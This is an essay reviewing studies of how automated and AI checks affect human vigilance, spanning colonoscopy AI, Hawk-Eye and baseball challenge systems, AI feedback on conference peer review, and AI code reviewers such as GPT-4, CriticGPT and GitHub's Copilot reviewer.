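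In MASAI, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and the researchers deliberately chose which ones would not get a second reading. When developers read code less closely because Copilot has already reviewed it, nobody has decided which parts can safely get less attention.

### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems now analyse the video and draw a box around anything suspicious. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. In two randomised trials that Sánchez describes, AI raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other.

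Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues asked in 2025 what happens when endoscopists who have become used to AI work without it. Using records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI into routine practice, they compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Nineteen experienced endoscopists carried out these 1,443 procedures. Sánchez reports that the endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A similar association remained after statistical adjustment.

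Unlike in the mammography experiments, the endoscopists' performance fell when the AI was absent. They could have compensated by looking harder, as the Norwegian cyclists did by taking more care when they rode without their usual helmets, but they apparently did not.

The study compares two periods without a control group, which is a serious weakness. Anything else that changed between them, such as the season or the mix of patients, could have caused the fall. The mix matters a great deal because nobody knows how many adenomas the patients had. If staff tended to use the AI for patients at higher risk, the patients examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal and notes that it does not establish a lasting loss of skill or identify a mechanism.

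A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

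| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced group did better with AI, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before having it. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp after losing AI were 0.93 times the starting odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is therefore unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is possible.

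The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for some patients when their work without it was measured, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once people no longer have AI. The results could also differ for other reasons. AI had not helped the experienced Norwegians, so they may never have relied on it. The Norwegian measure also ignores polyps under 5 millimetres, and small growths accounted for much of the larger of the two benefits found in the randomised trials. The inexperienced endoscopists had meanwhile gained well over a year of practice, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

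Pedersen and colleagues describe two other studies. Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists for three years after the introduction of AI and found that their detection without AI did not decline, though ordinary learning could again have masked a loss. Joel Troya and colleagues found that endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used AI. Endoscopists who get used to scanning less of the screen might keep doing so in procedures without AI, but nobody has shown that this happened in Poland.

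Developers with an AI reviewer are more like the Polish endoscopists. They might work without it during an outage or on a project that has not enabled it, but they would still use it for most reviews, so any habit of reading less closely would have little time to fade.

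## Tennis umpires and conference reviewers checked by a machine

Radiologists who work with a computer usually see its marks before they decide, but a tennis umpire calls the ball in or out first, and a machine may then overturn the call in front of the crowd. The prospect of being corrected could make umpires more or less careful, and tennis has unusually good records for finding out which.

### Hawk-Eye before and after challenges

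Hawk-Eye uses six to ten cameras to reconstruct a tennis ball's path and estimate where it landed, with an average error of 3.6 millimetres. In March 2006, top men's tournaments began letting players use it to challenge umpires' calls. Players had two or three challenges per set and lost one only if the umpire was right. A large stadium screen showed everyone where the ball had landed.

Some tournaments ran Hawk-Eye for television and data collection before players could use it to challenge calls. In *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) used those recordings to compare umpires' mistakes with and without challenges. Their data covered 109 men's singles matches from seven tournaments without challenges and 589 from 28 tournaments with them.

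The recordings showed where each ball landed but not what the umpires called, so the researchers worked out the calls from the play. If a player hit the ball out and still won the point, for example, the umpires must have failed to call it out. After 2006, a successful challenge could correct a wrong call, so the researchers also used challenge records to recover the original calls. Up to ten officials worked on each match, and the results describe the whole crew.

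Before challenges, umpires got 13.9% of calls wrong when the ball landed within 100 millimetres of the line, which is about one and a half ball widths. With challenges, the error rate fell by 1.1 percentage points after adjustment for the type of match and point, but this fall was not statistically significant. Without the adjustment, the fall was 1.4 points and was statistically significant.

The machine's corrections reduced errors much more than any change in the umpires did. Players challenged a little over 40% of the wrong calls in this range, and the share of close calls that stayed wrong fell from 13.9% to roughly 7.3%. It would have fallen to about 7.9% if the umpires had not changed. Evans's feedback parameter f is therefore about +0.1, a slight gain from extra caution, though the data are also compatible with zero. The data show no sign that umpires relaxed overall.

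### Fewer mistakes, but more of one kind

The umpires' behaviour changed most on the hardest calls, where the ball landed within 20 millimetres of the line. They called 42.8% of these balls in before challenges and 49% afterwards. Working back from the published figures gives roughly these rates of error:

| Balls within 20 mm of the line | Before challenges | With challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Landed out, called in | 25% | 34% |
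| Landed in, called out | 40% | 36% |
| All mistakes | 33% | 35% |

Umpires became more willing to call a doubtful ball in. They made fewer wrong "out" calls and more wrong "in" calls, and their total mistakes on these very close balls rose slightly, if at all. For balls 20 to 100 millimetres from the line, the mistake rate fell by about 2 percentage points. Those balls are four times as common as the very close ones, so the overall mistake rate could fall even though umpires misjudged more of the balls that had just missed the line.

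The table also suggests that umpires had been too quick to call balls out. Slightly more than half of these balls were in, so calling 49% of them in was closer to the true share than calling 42.8% in. The two kinds of mistake became more equal, which players might think fairer, but umpires were no better at telling which balls were in. Almog and colleagues checked this by plotting how often umpires called a ball in against where it landed. Near the line, the curve was about as steep in both periods. It would have been flatter if umpires had stopped paying attention and steeper if they had looked harder.

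The shift is less certain than the size of these changes suggests, because the data from before challenges were introduced cover only seven tournaments. When the researchers accounted for this small number, the rise in mistakes on balls just outside the line had a p-value of .052. The difference between that rise and the fall in mistakes on balls just inside the line was still significant (p = .034), but not when they compared only events that appeared in both periods (p = .152).

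The shift also took more than a year to appear fully, so a study of the first few months might have found no change.

### The cost of being overruled

Umpires had a good reason to fear wrong "out" calls more. If they wrongly let a ball stand and a player successfully challenges, the challenger wins the point, which is the correct result. But a wrong "out" call stops play, and the rally can't be resumed. The umpire then has to decide whether the opponent could have reached the ball, and either award the point or have it replayed, which often leaves one of the players furious.

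Almog and colleagues built a model to estimate how much umpires dislike being overruled. In the model, a correct call is worth 1 to the umpire and a mistake that nobody challenges is worth 0. A mistake that Hawk-Eye overturns is worth 1 + c, where c is the penalty for being overruled.

If c is 0, the umpire is as happy with a corrected mistake as with a correct call, and Hawk-Eye is only a safety net. If c is −1, a corrected mistake feels as bad as an uncorrected one. If c is below −1, the umpire would prefer that the mistake go uncorrected.

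The umpire can respond by paying closer attention and by changing how sure they need to be before calling a ball out. Paying closer attention makes calls more accurate but takes effort, so it is worth doing only if the penalty for mistakes is large enough. The researchers used the matches without challenges to estimate how much effort attention takes, and then asked what penalties would explain the calls umpires made once players could challenge.

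They estimated c at −1.37 for wrong "out" calls and −0.90 for wrong "in" calls. An overturned "out" call was therefore worth −0.37, and they concluded that umpires cared 37% more about this kind of mistake. That figure applies only to mistakes that players challenged, about 45% of wrong "out" calls. Averaged over all wrong "out" calls, challenged or not, the value was 0.45 × −0.37, or about −0.17. The average for wrong "in" calls was about 0.04.

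Now suppose an umpire thinks the probability that a ball was in is p. Calling it in is the better choice when

p + 0.04(1 − p) > −0.17p + (1 − p)

which means when p is above about 0.45. Without challenges the threshold would be 0.5. An umpire who is 47% sure that a ball was in would therefore have called it out before 2006 and in afterwards, without seeing it any better or worse.

The same model shows how having mistakes corrected could make people careless. If being overruled carried no penalty (c = 0 for both kinds of mistake), the average penalty for a mistake would be only a little over half what it was before, because players would get so many mistakes corrected. Umpires would then have much less reason to make the effort to pay attention. With the estimated penalties, the embarrassment of being overruled roughly offsets this effect.

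These estimates deserve less trust than the error rates because the model attributes any change in the umpires' calls to the penalty, including changes with another cause. A November 2026 revision of the paper leaves the model out. The comparison also understates the effect of exposure in one respect, because television commentators could already use Hawk-Eye to point out mistakes before players could challenge calls.

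### Baseball umpires under the same kind of check

Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls a strike if the pitch passed through the strike zone and a ball if it missed. The batter, pitcher or catcher can now challenge the call, and a camera system decides. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.1 million calls from 2015 to 2026. In the part of the 2026 season it covers, players made 8,447 challenges, and 53.6% succeeded.

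The researchers separated where umpires drew the edge of the zone from how sharply their calls switched from strike to ball at that edge. A careless umpire would call similar pitches differently, making the switch less sharp. In 2026 the edge moved inwards, towards the machine's zone, by more than expected from the trend of earlier years. Sharpness continued to improve in line with its earlier trend. As in tennis, umpires seem to have changed their threshold without paying noticeably more or less attention.

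Changeups, a type of slow pitch, show how total mistakes can fall while one kind rises. These figures cover pitches near the edge of the zone:

| Changeups | 2015–2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the zone, called strikes | 40.8% | 20.2% |
| Inside the zone, called balls | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| All mistakes | 26.9% | 19.2% |

The challenge system may not be the cause, because the league changed the official definition of the strike zone in the same year. The researchers judged calls from every season against the 2026 zone, so some of the earlier "mistakes" may have been correct under the definition used at the time. They tried to adjust for the new definition when they estimated the edge, but every umpire got both changes at once.

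The umpires' response is easier to see after individual corrections. When a successful challenge showed that an umpire's strike zone was too small at one edge, the umpire called a slightly larger zone at that edge for the rest of the game. The opposite correction had a similar but weaker effect, which could be due to chance. Neither effect was detectable by the umpire's next game. Almog and colleagues found that tennis umpires also responded within a match. After Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, their later calls shifted towards "in" by 11.5 percentage points more than after an unsuccessful challenge to an "out" call.

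### AI feedback on conference reviews

Conference reviewers have more time than umpires, and usually no machine can settle whether a review is right. In late 2024, the organisers of ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference that had received 11,603 papers, tested whether an AI system could improve reviews. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised study of 44,831 reviews, about half of which they selected for feedback.

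About an hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, the system checked it for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It sent the reviewer suggestions, which only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could see. The reviewer could revise the review or ignore the suggestions. The system gave feedback on 18,946 reviews, and most of the other selected reviews were already good enough not to need any.

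| | Not selected | Selected for feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Words added to the review | 7 | 21 |
| Length of authors' reply, in words | 807 | 855 |
| Length of reviewer's answer, in words | 110 | 116 |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. The revised reviews grew by 80 words on average. The length differences in the table are statistically significant but small, except for the words added. Acceptance did not differ significantly between papers with at least one selected review and papers with none.

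Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, Thakkar and colleagues chose these examples from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received. The result therefore shows that following the feedback made reviews better to read, but not how much the average review improved.

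A reviewer can also improve a review without reading the paper more closely. In one published example, a reviewer complained that a method was tested on too few kinds of task. The AI suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. The system was not meant to add new ideas, and nobody measured whether reviewers found more errors in the papers. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?*, a 2026 study of the same system, found that most revisions elaborated or clarified existing points, and that experienced reviewers were less likely to revise their reviews at all.

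The trial could not have detected whether reviewers became less careful because they expected help. Feedback came after they had submitted a full review, and went to a random selection of reviews, so if expecting it made people write careless first drafts, it should have done so in both groups. The comparison shows only what reviewers do once they receive corrections.

Hawk-Eye made umpires uncomfortable by overruling them in public. ICLR's system could not overrule anyone, and the authors and other reviewers never saw its suggestions. Reviewers still changed more than a quarter of reviews, so people will sometimes do extra work in response to a private correction.

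### An AI review for every paper

AAAI-26, another large AI conference, went further by having an AI review the papers themselves. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. Each paper also had at least two human reviews in the first round. The AI gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

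In a survey with 5,834 responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures. The gap was largest for identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a five-point scale. But respondents also thought the AI made more technical errors of its own and gave too much weight to minor issues.

The researchers also tested the AI review system by having a language model insert 783 errors into published papers, one at a time. The system found 64% of them. No human reviewers took the same test, so we don't know how many errors they would have found, or whether they would have found the ones the AI missed. In the survey, which collected only opinions on this, 49% of the reviewers and senior committee members who answered thought the AI had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 47% thought it had raised concerns a human would have struggled to find.

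The pilot did not measure whether human effort changed. Every paper got an AI review, so there was no comparison group, and the study reports neither the time reviewers spent nor the errors they found. Only 14% of the reviewers and committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, but someone could ignore the AI's opinion and still read less carefully because the AI had covered the details. The high ratings for the AI don't show whether reviewers relaxed either, since nobody knows how good the human reviews would have been without it.

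### When the AI reviewer runs after human approval

When an AI reviewer examines a pull request after a developer approves it but before the project merges it, the developer is in a position like the umpire's, because the developer commits to a verdict first. Whether the developer becomes more careful depends largely on how it feels to be corrected, which c measures in the tennis model.

For many developers c may be close to 0. The AI's comment appears on a web page rather than a stadium screen, and the author fixes the bug before it reaches anyone. Almog and colleagues expect people to rely on the machine more when they care more about the final result than about their own performance. A developer who just wants the software to work may be pleased that the AI caught the bug, and may read the next change faster. Almog and colleagues also cite a study in which inexperienced football referees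 relied on real-time feedback in case their first decisions were wrong. The recruiters who spent less time on applications when their AI was more accurate had a similar reason to save effort, although they saw its advice before deciding.

A team could make c more negative by recording who approved each change that turned out to contain a bug. In Cymek's monitoring experiment, people who expected individual feedback worked about as hard as those working alone. For this to work, though, the AI would have to be right nearly all the time. Hawk-Eye's readings are close to the truth, but a developer who gets many false alarms from an AI reviewer can reasonably dismiss a correction as one more false alarm.

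Exposure could also skew reviewers' judgement, as it seems to have done in tennis. An AI reviewer that runs only after approval can reveal when a reviewer approved bad code but not when they held up good code, so the safest response for reviewers is to approve less and request more changes. Bugs might then fall while needless delays rise, but a team that counted only bugs would see just the improvement. Reviewers might also concentrate on the kinds of bug the AI can find, because the AI would not expose mistakes in overall design.

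A reviewer who relies on a later check also relies on someone to keep it running. Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an electronic system in 2025. PBS's *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system* (2025) reports that someone accidentally switched the system off for three points during a match, and it missed a shot that had clearly landed out.

Even where corrections make reviewers more careful, they may need to be frequent. Baseball umpires got several challenges in a typical game, and the effect of a correction was no longer detectable by the next one. A developer whose approvals the AI contradicts once a month would have much longer to forget each correction.

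## Professional developers given a machine-written code review

A code reviewer usually sees the AI's comments first. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how those comments affect the developer's own review. They planted defects in short programs and had 29 developers review them, sometimes starting from an AI review and sometimes without one. Developers who started from a GPT-4 review found no more of the planted defects than developers working alone.

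### How the experiment worked

The developers had an average of 11.4 years of programming experience. All but one were working as professionals, and the exception had done so before returning to university. The researchers asked each developer to review three programs, one under each of these conditions:

- **No AI review.** The developer started from nothing.
- **GPT-4 review.** The developer started from a review that GPT-4 had written when asked for a detailed one.
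- **Complete review.** The developer started from a list of every seeded defect in the program, with nothing else on it.

The researchers wrote the complete review themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers that a machine had generated it. The review stood in for the output of an AI much better than any that existed at the time.

The study used six programs, including a maze generator, a tic-tac-toe game and a to-do list, each written in both Java and Python. The 12 versions ranged from 75 to 528 lines and contained 48 seeded defects in total. About two-thirds of the defects in Python and over three-quarters of those in Java were problems that did not make the program give wrong answers, such as duplicated code, overlong functions and misleading documentation. The rest were functional faults, such as a number converter that used base 8 for hexadecimal instead of base 16.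 Real code reviews turn up a similar mix.

The AI's comments appeared in the code editor, attached to particular lines. Developers could delete them, reword them or add their own. The analysis uses 72 reviews, 24 per condition, which the researchers selected so that each condition covered the same programs equally often.

| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review provided | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
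| Provided issues that developers kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Seeded defects found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Except where the table says otherwise, these figures are averages per review.

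### Longer reviews, but no more seeded defects

GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the seeded defects on average. The developers who started from them ended up with a median of 50%, so they seem to have found perhaps one in seven of the defects GPT-4 had missed. This figure is very rough because it compares an average with a median. The developers may also have deleted some of GPT-4's correct comments.

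Their reviews contained more issues, but the extra ones were mostly minor. Two developers from outside the experiment rated severity from 1 to 3. The seeded defects averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and the other issues that GPT-4 raised averaged 1.6. The two raters agreed only moderately, so the small gap between the last two averages means little. The reviews were also longer, at 28 sentences instead of 16.

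Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised. The averages in the table give 81%, so the 89% is presumably an average of each review's percentage. Either figure reflects how easy it is to leave a comment in place more than how good the comments were. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) measured how often code suggestions ended up in the code, which requires someone to make a change. It found that 16.6% of suggestions from AI agents did, compared with 56.5% of those from people.

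Developers at work seem to filter AI comments. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of those asked had dismissed AI comments or flagged them as unhelpful, and only 4% mostly ignored them.

### Where the developers looked

Developers without an AI review commented on 484 different lines in total, while those who started from GPT-4's review commented on 371. Tufano and colleagues conclude that developers focused on the places the AI had pointed out instead of searching elsewhere.

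The line counts are weaker evidence for this than they appear. On average, at least two people in each condition reviewed the same version of a program, and those in the GPT-4 condition received identical comments. If two reviewers kept most of those comments, they would comment on many of the same lines even if each searched the rest of the program as carefully as they would have without GPT-4's review. The number of lines that each individual review covered did not differ significantly between conditions. The researchers also did not track where anyone looked, and developers can examine lines without commenting on them.

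The number of issues the developers found themselves is a more useful measure. Those given GPT-4's review added about 4.7 issues to the ones they kept from it, while unaided developers found 7.7. The aided developers may have searched less, or GPT-4 may have already listed some of the issues they would have found.

Overlap is easier to remove from the results for the complete review, because it listed only seeded defects. Developers who received it reported 9.6 issues, of which 4.0 came from the list, so they found about 5.6 others. Unaided developers reported 7.7, including roughly two seeded defects, which leaves about 5.7 others. By these averages, developers given a short, accurate list found about as many additional issues as those given nothing.

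This result doesn't fit well with the idea that any AI review stops people from looking elsewhere. The number of issues to check may matter, since GPT-4's reviews listed more than twice as many and many were trivial. The difference between the two conditions could also be due to chance.

Other experiments do show that reviewers' attention is easy to steer. Tufano and colleagues describe one by Fregnan and colleagues, in which 106 people were more likely to find a bug if its file came earlier in the review. In another, by Spadini and colleagues, showing 85 reviewers existing comments helped them find particular types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. So steering helps when the comments point to the right kind of problem. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues checks an AI comment by going to the line it's attached to and forming a view there. That is a sensible way to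 verify the comment, but it won't reveal a bug in a file the AI didn't comment on.

### Why unchanged time matters

On average, the developers took about 15 minutes longer with either kind of AI review than without one, although the differences were not statistically significant and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 timings as faulty. The developers should have finished sooner if they had treated the AI review as a reason to do less work. Tufano and colleagues attribute the lack of any time saving to the work of reading, understanding and checking the AI's comments.

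Simple idleness is therefore unlikely to explain why developers did not find more defects. Those given the complete review spent 17 minutes reading and writing comments, while those writing from scratch spent 12. That difference accounts for only five of the 15 extra minutes, so developers with the complete review do not seem to have rushed the rest of the task to make up the time.

But they may still have spent less time searching for new defects. Their time on the code includes time spent checking the AI's comments, which the recordings cannot separate from time spent searching. A developer who used half of the same 40 minutes to verify comments would spend less time examining what the AI had not flagged, even with the same effort. The circuit-board inspectors who worked with a robot also took as long as those who worked alone.

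There is also little sign that the AI review made developers feel safer, as risk compensation would require. Their confidence in the finished review barely differed between conditions. Even those given a complete list of the seeded defects could not know that it was complete. Tufano and colleagues suggest that confidence depends mainly on understanding the program, which a list of problems does little to help with.

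Review time that didn't change in an experiment may still change at work. These developers knew that software was recording what they did in the editor. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 41% of developers felt pressure to review faster at least half the time. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after a company introduced an AI reviewer, but *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (2026) reports that the median time fell by 30.8% at Atlassian, a software company. Neither figure measures only the time a person spends reading code, because a pull request also stays open while people wait for one another.

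### How strong is the evidence?

The main result, that GPT-4's review made no difference to how many seeded defects developers found, is much less certain than the identical medians make it look. After adjustment for the program, the type of defect and the developer's experience, the odds of finding a defect were almost exactly the same with and without GPT-4. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about half to about twice the odds without it. For a developer who finds 50% of defects alone, this corresponds to a rate between 33% and 67% with GPT-4's review, so the review could be substantially helpful or substantially harmful.

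Even this range is probably too narrow, because the analysis appears to treat defects as independent. Whether a developer finds one defect in a program is related to whether they find the next. Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that the study may be too small and call for replications.

The setting also differs from ordinary code review. The developers read short, complete programs, whereas a pull request usually changes a few parts of a much larger system. They would never have to maintain the code, and no user would suffer from a bug they missed. Some may have had no experience with AI reviewers, and so no chance to learn how far to trust one. For these reasons, the experiment is a poor guide to what happens after months of use. The defects were at least not too easy, since developers found every seeded defect in only 12 of 48 reviews in the two conditions without the complete list.

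Some later descriptions overstate the result. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) says the experiment showed that starting from an AI review is counterproductive. The developers found as many seeded defects with the AI review as without it, so "no clear benefit" would be more accurate.

### When the machine finds more than the person

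Another experiment found that an AI review did help. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to find problems in code. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python. Some started with a review that CriticGPT had written, which they could edit, cut or extend.

Other contractors then rated the reviews without knowing who or what had written them. People with CriticGPT's help wrote substantially more comprehensive reviews than people alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. People mostly contributed by removing mistakes, so the joint reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's. They often kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added new ones.

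The same behaviour could explain both experiments, though their results seem to conflict. If people mainly edit the machine's list, the final review will contain about as many defects as the machine found. Contractors improved by starting from CriticGPT's list because it caught more bugs than they did. Tufano's developers gained nothing from GPT-4's review, which contained slightly fewer of the seeded defects than developers found alone. Developers who received the complete review kept nearly everything on it and ended up with nearly every defect.

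If this explanation is right, an AI reviewer's effect on net detection depends heavily on how good the AI is, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

### What AI reviewers catch in 2026

AI reviewers based on GPT-4 often found different problems than people did. Crupi and colleagues collected 447 comments in which human reviewers had recommended an improvement to open-source code. GPT-4 Turbo, reviewing the same changes, made only 10% of those recommendations. It also made many others, and the researchers judged about 40% of a sample of these to be meaningful.

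More recent models are much better at finding bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change was merged and missed the other half. The AI reviewers were not told that there was a bug.

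In its five most important comments, the best AI reviewer, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs. It found 79.6% of the bugs human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%. A review by Opus 5 cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

Yang and colleagues estimate that people and the AI together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, assuming that people would still find every bug they had found without the AI. If people stopped reviewing altogether, detection would fall to the AI's 71.9%. On this benchmark, relaxing could therefore lower detection by at most about 10 percentage points, and the AI alone would catch more than the 50% that people caught.

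That calculation is reassuring, but it depends on how the researchers built the benchmark. People caught 50% because the researchers chose equal numbers of caught and missed bugs, although they did find the two kinds about equally often. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has ever found. The AI reviewers' performance fell by up to 25.5% on two large private codebases at one company, where fewer of the bugs were visible in the changed lines and more required knowledge of the project. People were better than AI at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, which were the majority of the defects in Tufano's experiment.

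An AI reviewer's approval can be a weak sign that code is correct. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches written by AI agents, each patch at three levels of effort. All the patches had passed a standard set of tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Even the best combination of model and effort accepted 45% of the wrong patches. False alarms were much rarer, occurring in 27 of 315 reviews of correct patches.

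These patches were unusually hard to judge because the researchers picked ones whose faults ordinary tests miss. The stricter standard may also have been too strict, since 32 of the 55 wrong patches failed on behaviour that the original request may not have required. Still, patches that look right and pass their tests are the kind a busy developer would be tempted to approve after an AI has approved them.

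AI reviewers are therefore closer to Tufano's complete review than GPT-4 was, at least for bugs in open-source code. But the complete review contained no false or trivial comments, whereas Opus 5 reported about six findings per pull request, and Yang and colleagues did not measure how many of those were false or trivial.

The complete review also left no seeded defects for the developers to find, so it can show that people accept correct comments, but not how they handle the few serious defects that a very good AI reviewer misses. Developers increasingly work with such reviewers, and they will have had far longer than one session to learn that the AI is usually right.

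### Showing the AI review first, on request or last

Tufano and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the AI's comments only after they have submitted their own, so the comments cannot bias them. Crupi and colleagues also recommend AI review as a further check after the human one. Neither study tested that order. Tufano's experiment compared seeing the AI review first with never seeing it.

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of offering AI help at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. Ten participants each reviewed two real pull requests. For one, the AI provided a summary and a list of possible problems before they started, while for the other it only answered their questions. The researchers designed the second version partly in response to Tufano's finding, hoping that people would examine all the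 code if the AI hadn't highlighted parts of it first.

Most participants preferred to have the AI's review first, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Some preferred to ask questions when they knew the code well or wanted to stay in control. One worried about being influenced by the AI's suggestions and missing something else. Another thought a team that now misses ten problems might miss only two with such a tool. The study recorded opinions and did not count the defects people found, so it does not show who was right.

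Reviewers' preferences may be a poor guide here. A summary makes a large change easier to start on, but a reviewer who likes it for that reason may not notice what it leads them to overlook. One participant said they would let the AI do most of the work on a small, low-risk change. That might be reasonable, provided the reviewer can tell which changes are low-risk before reading them.

Some participants suggested a compromise: the reviewer looks for problems first, then asks the AI whether there are any more. The best support for this comes from Kunar's experiment on computer-aided detection, where marks shown later worked better than marks shown immediately. But few people in that experiment looked at the marks when they had the choice, so a developer who has finished a review might not bother to ask the AI.

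Delaying the AI's comments has drawbacks too. The human reviewer spends time on routine mistakes that the AI would have caught, and the code's author waits longer to hear about them. One WirelessCar participant suggested giving the AI review to the author before anyone else sees the code. This would avoid steering the reviewer towards particular lines, but it would leave fewer defects for the reviewer to find, and people tend to miss things they rarely encounter.

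The question was still open in 2026. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), a research agenda, calls for controlled experiments comparing unprompted warnings with explanations that reviewers request, and for measuring whether reviewers verify the AI's claims.

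## GitHub's Copilot reviewer and human review in open-source projects

Experiments such as Tufano's last a single session, but open-source projects on GitHub keep a public record of pull requests, comments and merges, so researchers can follow people for months after an AI reviewer is added. The record shows what people did on the site, but not how closely they read the code.

In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) used these records to study Copilot's reviewer, which GitHub released as a public preview in February 2025. Their data covered 3,937 Python projects and about 975,000 pull requests from March 2024 to February 2026. Maintainers decide whether a project merges a change. The study compared 689 maintainers who began using the reviewer with 1,902 who did not.

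Using Copilot's reviewer is estimated to have led maintainers to review about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each. Copilot may have written the extra comments, so they don't necessarily mean that people worked harder.

### Comparing maintainers who started at different times

Suppose a maintainer starts using Copilot in May and goes from 10 reviews a month to 14, while a maintainer who has not started using it goes from 10 to 12 over the same months. The first maintainer would probably have gained about 2 reviews a month without Copilot, so the estimated effect of Copilot is the other 2. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

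Xu and colleagues used a "staggered" version because maintainers began using Copilot in different months. A maintainer who started in May is a poor comparison for one who started in September, since Copilot may still be changing how the May starter works. The researchers therefore compared the maintainers who started each month only with those who had not started yet, then averaged the results.

The method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without Copilot. We have good reason to doubt this because, although GitHub chose the release date, maintainers and their projects mostly chose whether and when to use the reviewer. A maintainer may start using Copilot because a busy period is beginning, or because the project has begun using AI to write code. Either would bring more pull requests even without an AI reviewer.

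The definition of a starter adds to the problem, because Copilot can appear in a maintainer's reviews only in a month when that maintainer has something to review. Every starter is therefore active in the first month, while some of the comparison group may be idle. Xu and colleagues dropped the first pull request that Copilot reviewed for each maintainer, but any burst of work around that pull request stays in the data. They found that human submissions jumped in the first month, soon returned to their earlier level and later fell below the comparison group's. They think contributors welcomed the new reviewer and then lost their enthusiasm. If maintainers adopted Copilot when they were busy, that would also explain the jump and return, though not necessarily the later drop.

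A maintainer also counts as a starter after a single Copilot review, even if Copilot rarely appears again. Light use seems to be common with AI reviewers. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) looked at 178 established projects that had set up one of 16 AI review tools and found no comments from the tool in 66 of them.

Xu and colleagues tried to allow for this by measuring the share of each maintainer's pull requests that Copilot reviewed. The estimated increase in human submissions was then 0.216 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.234. They mark the result as highly significant in their table, but the estimate is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

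### Who wrote the extra comments?

Xu and colleagues measure the number of review comments per pull request that the maintainer checked. They do not mention removing Copilot's own comments, and they describe the result as maintainers having more comments to review, which makes most sense if Copilot's are included.

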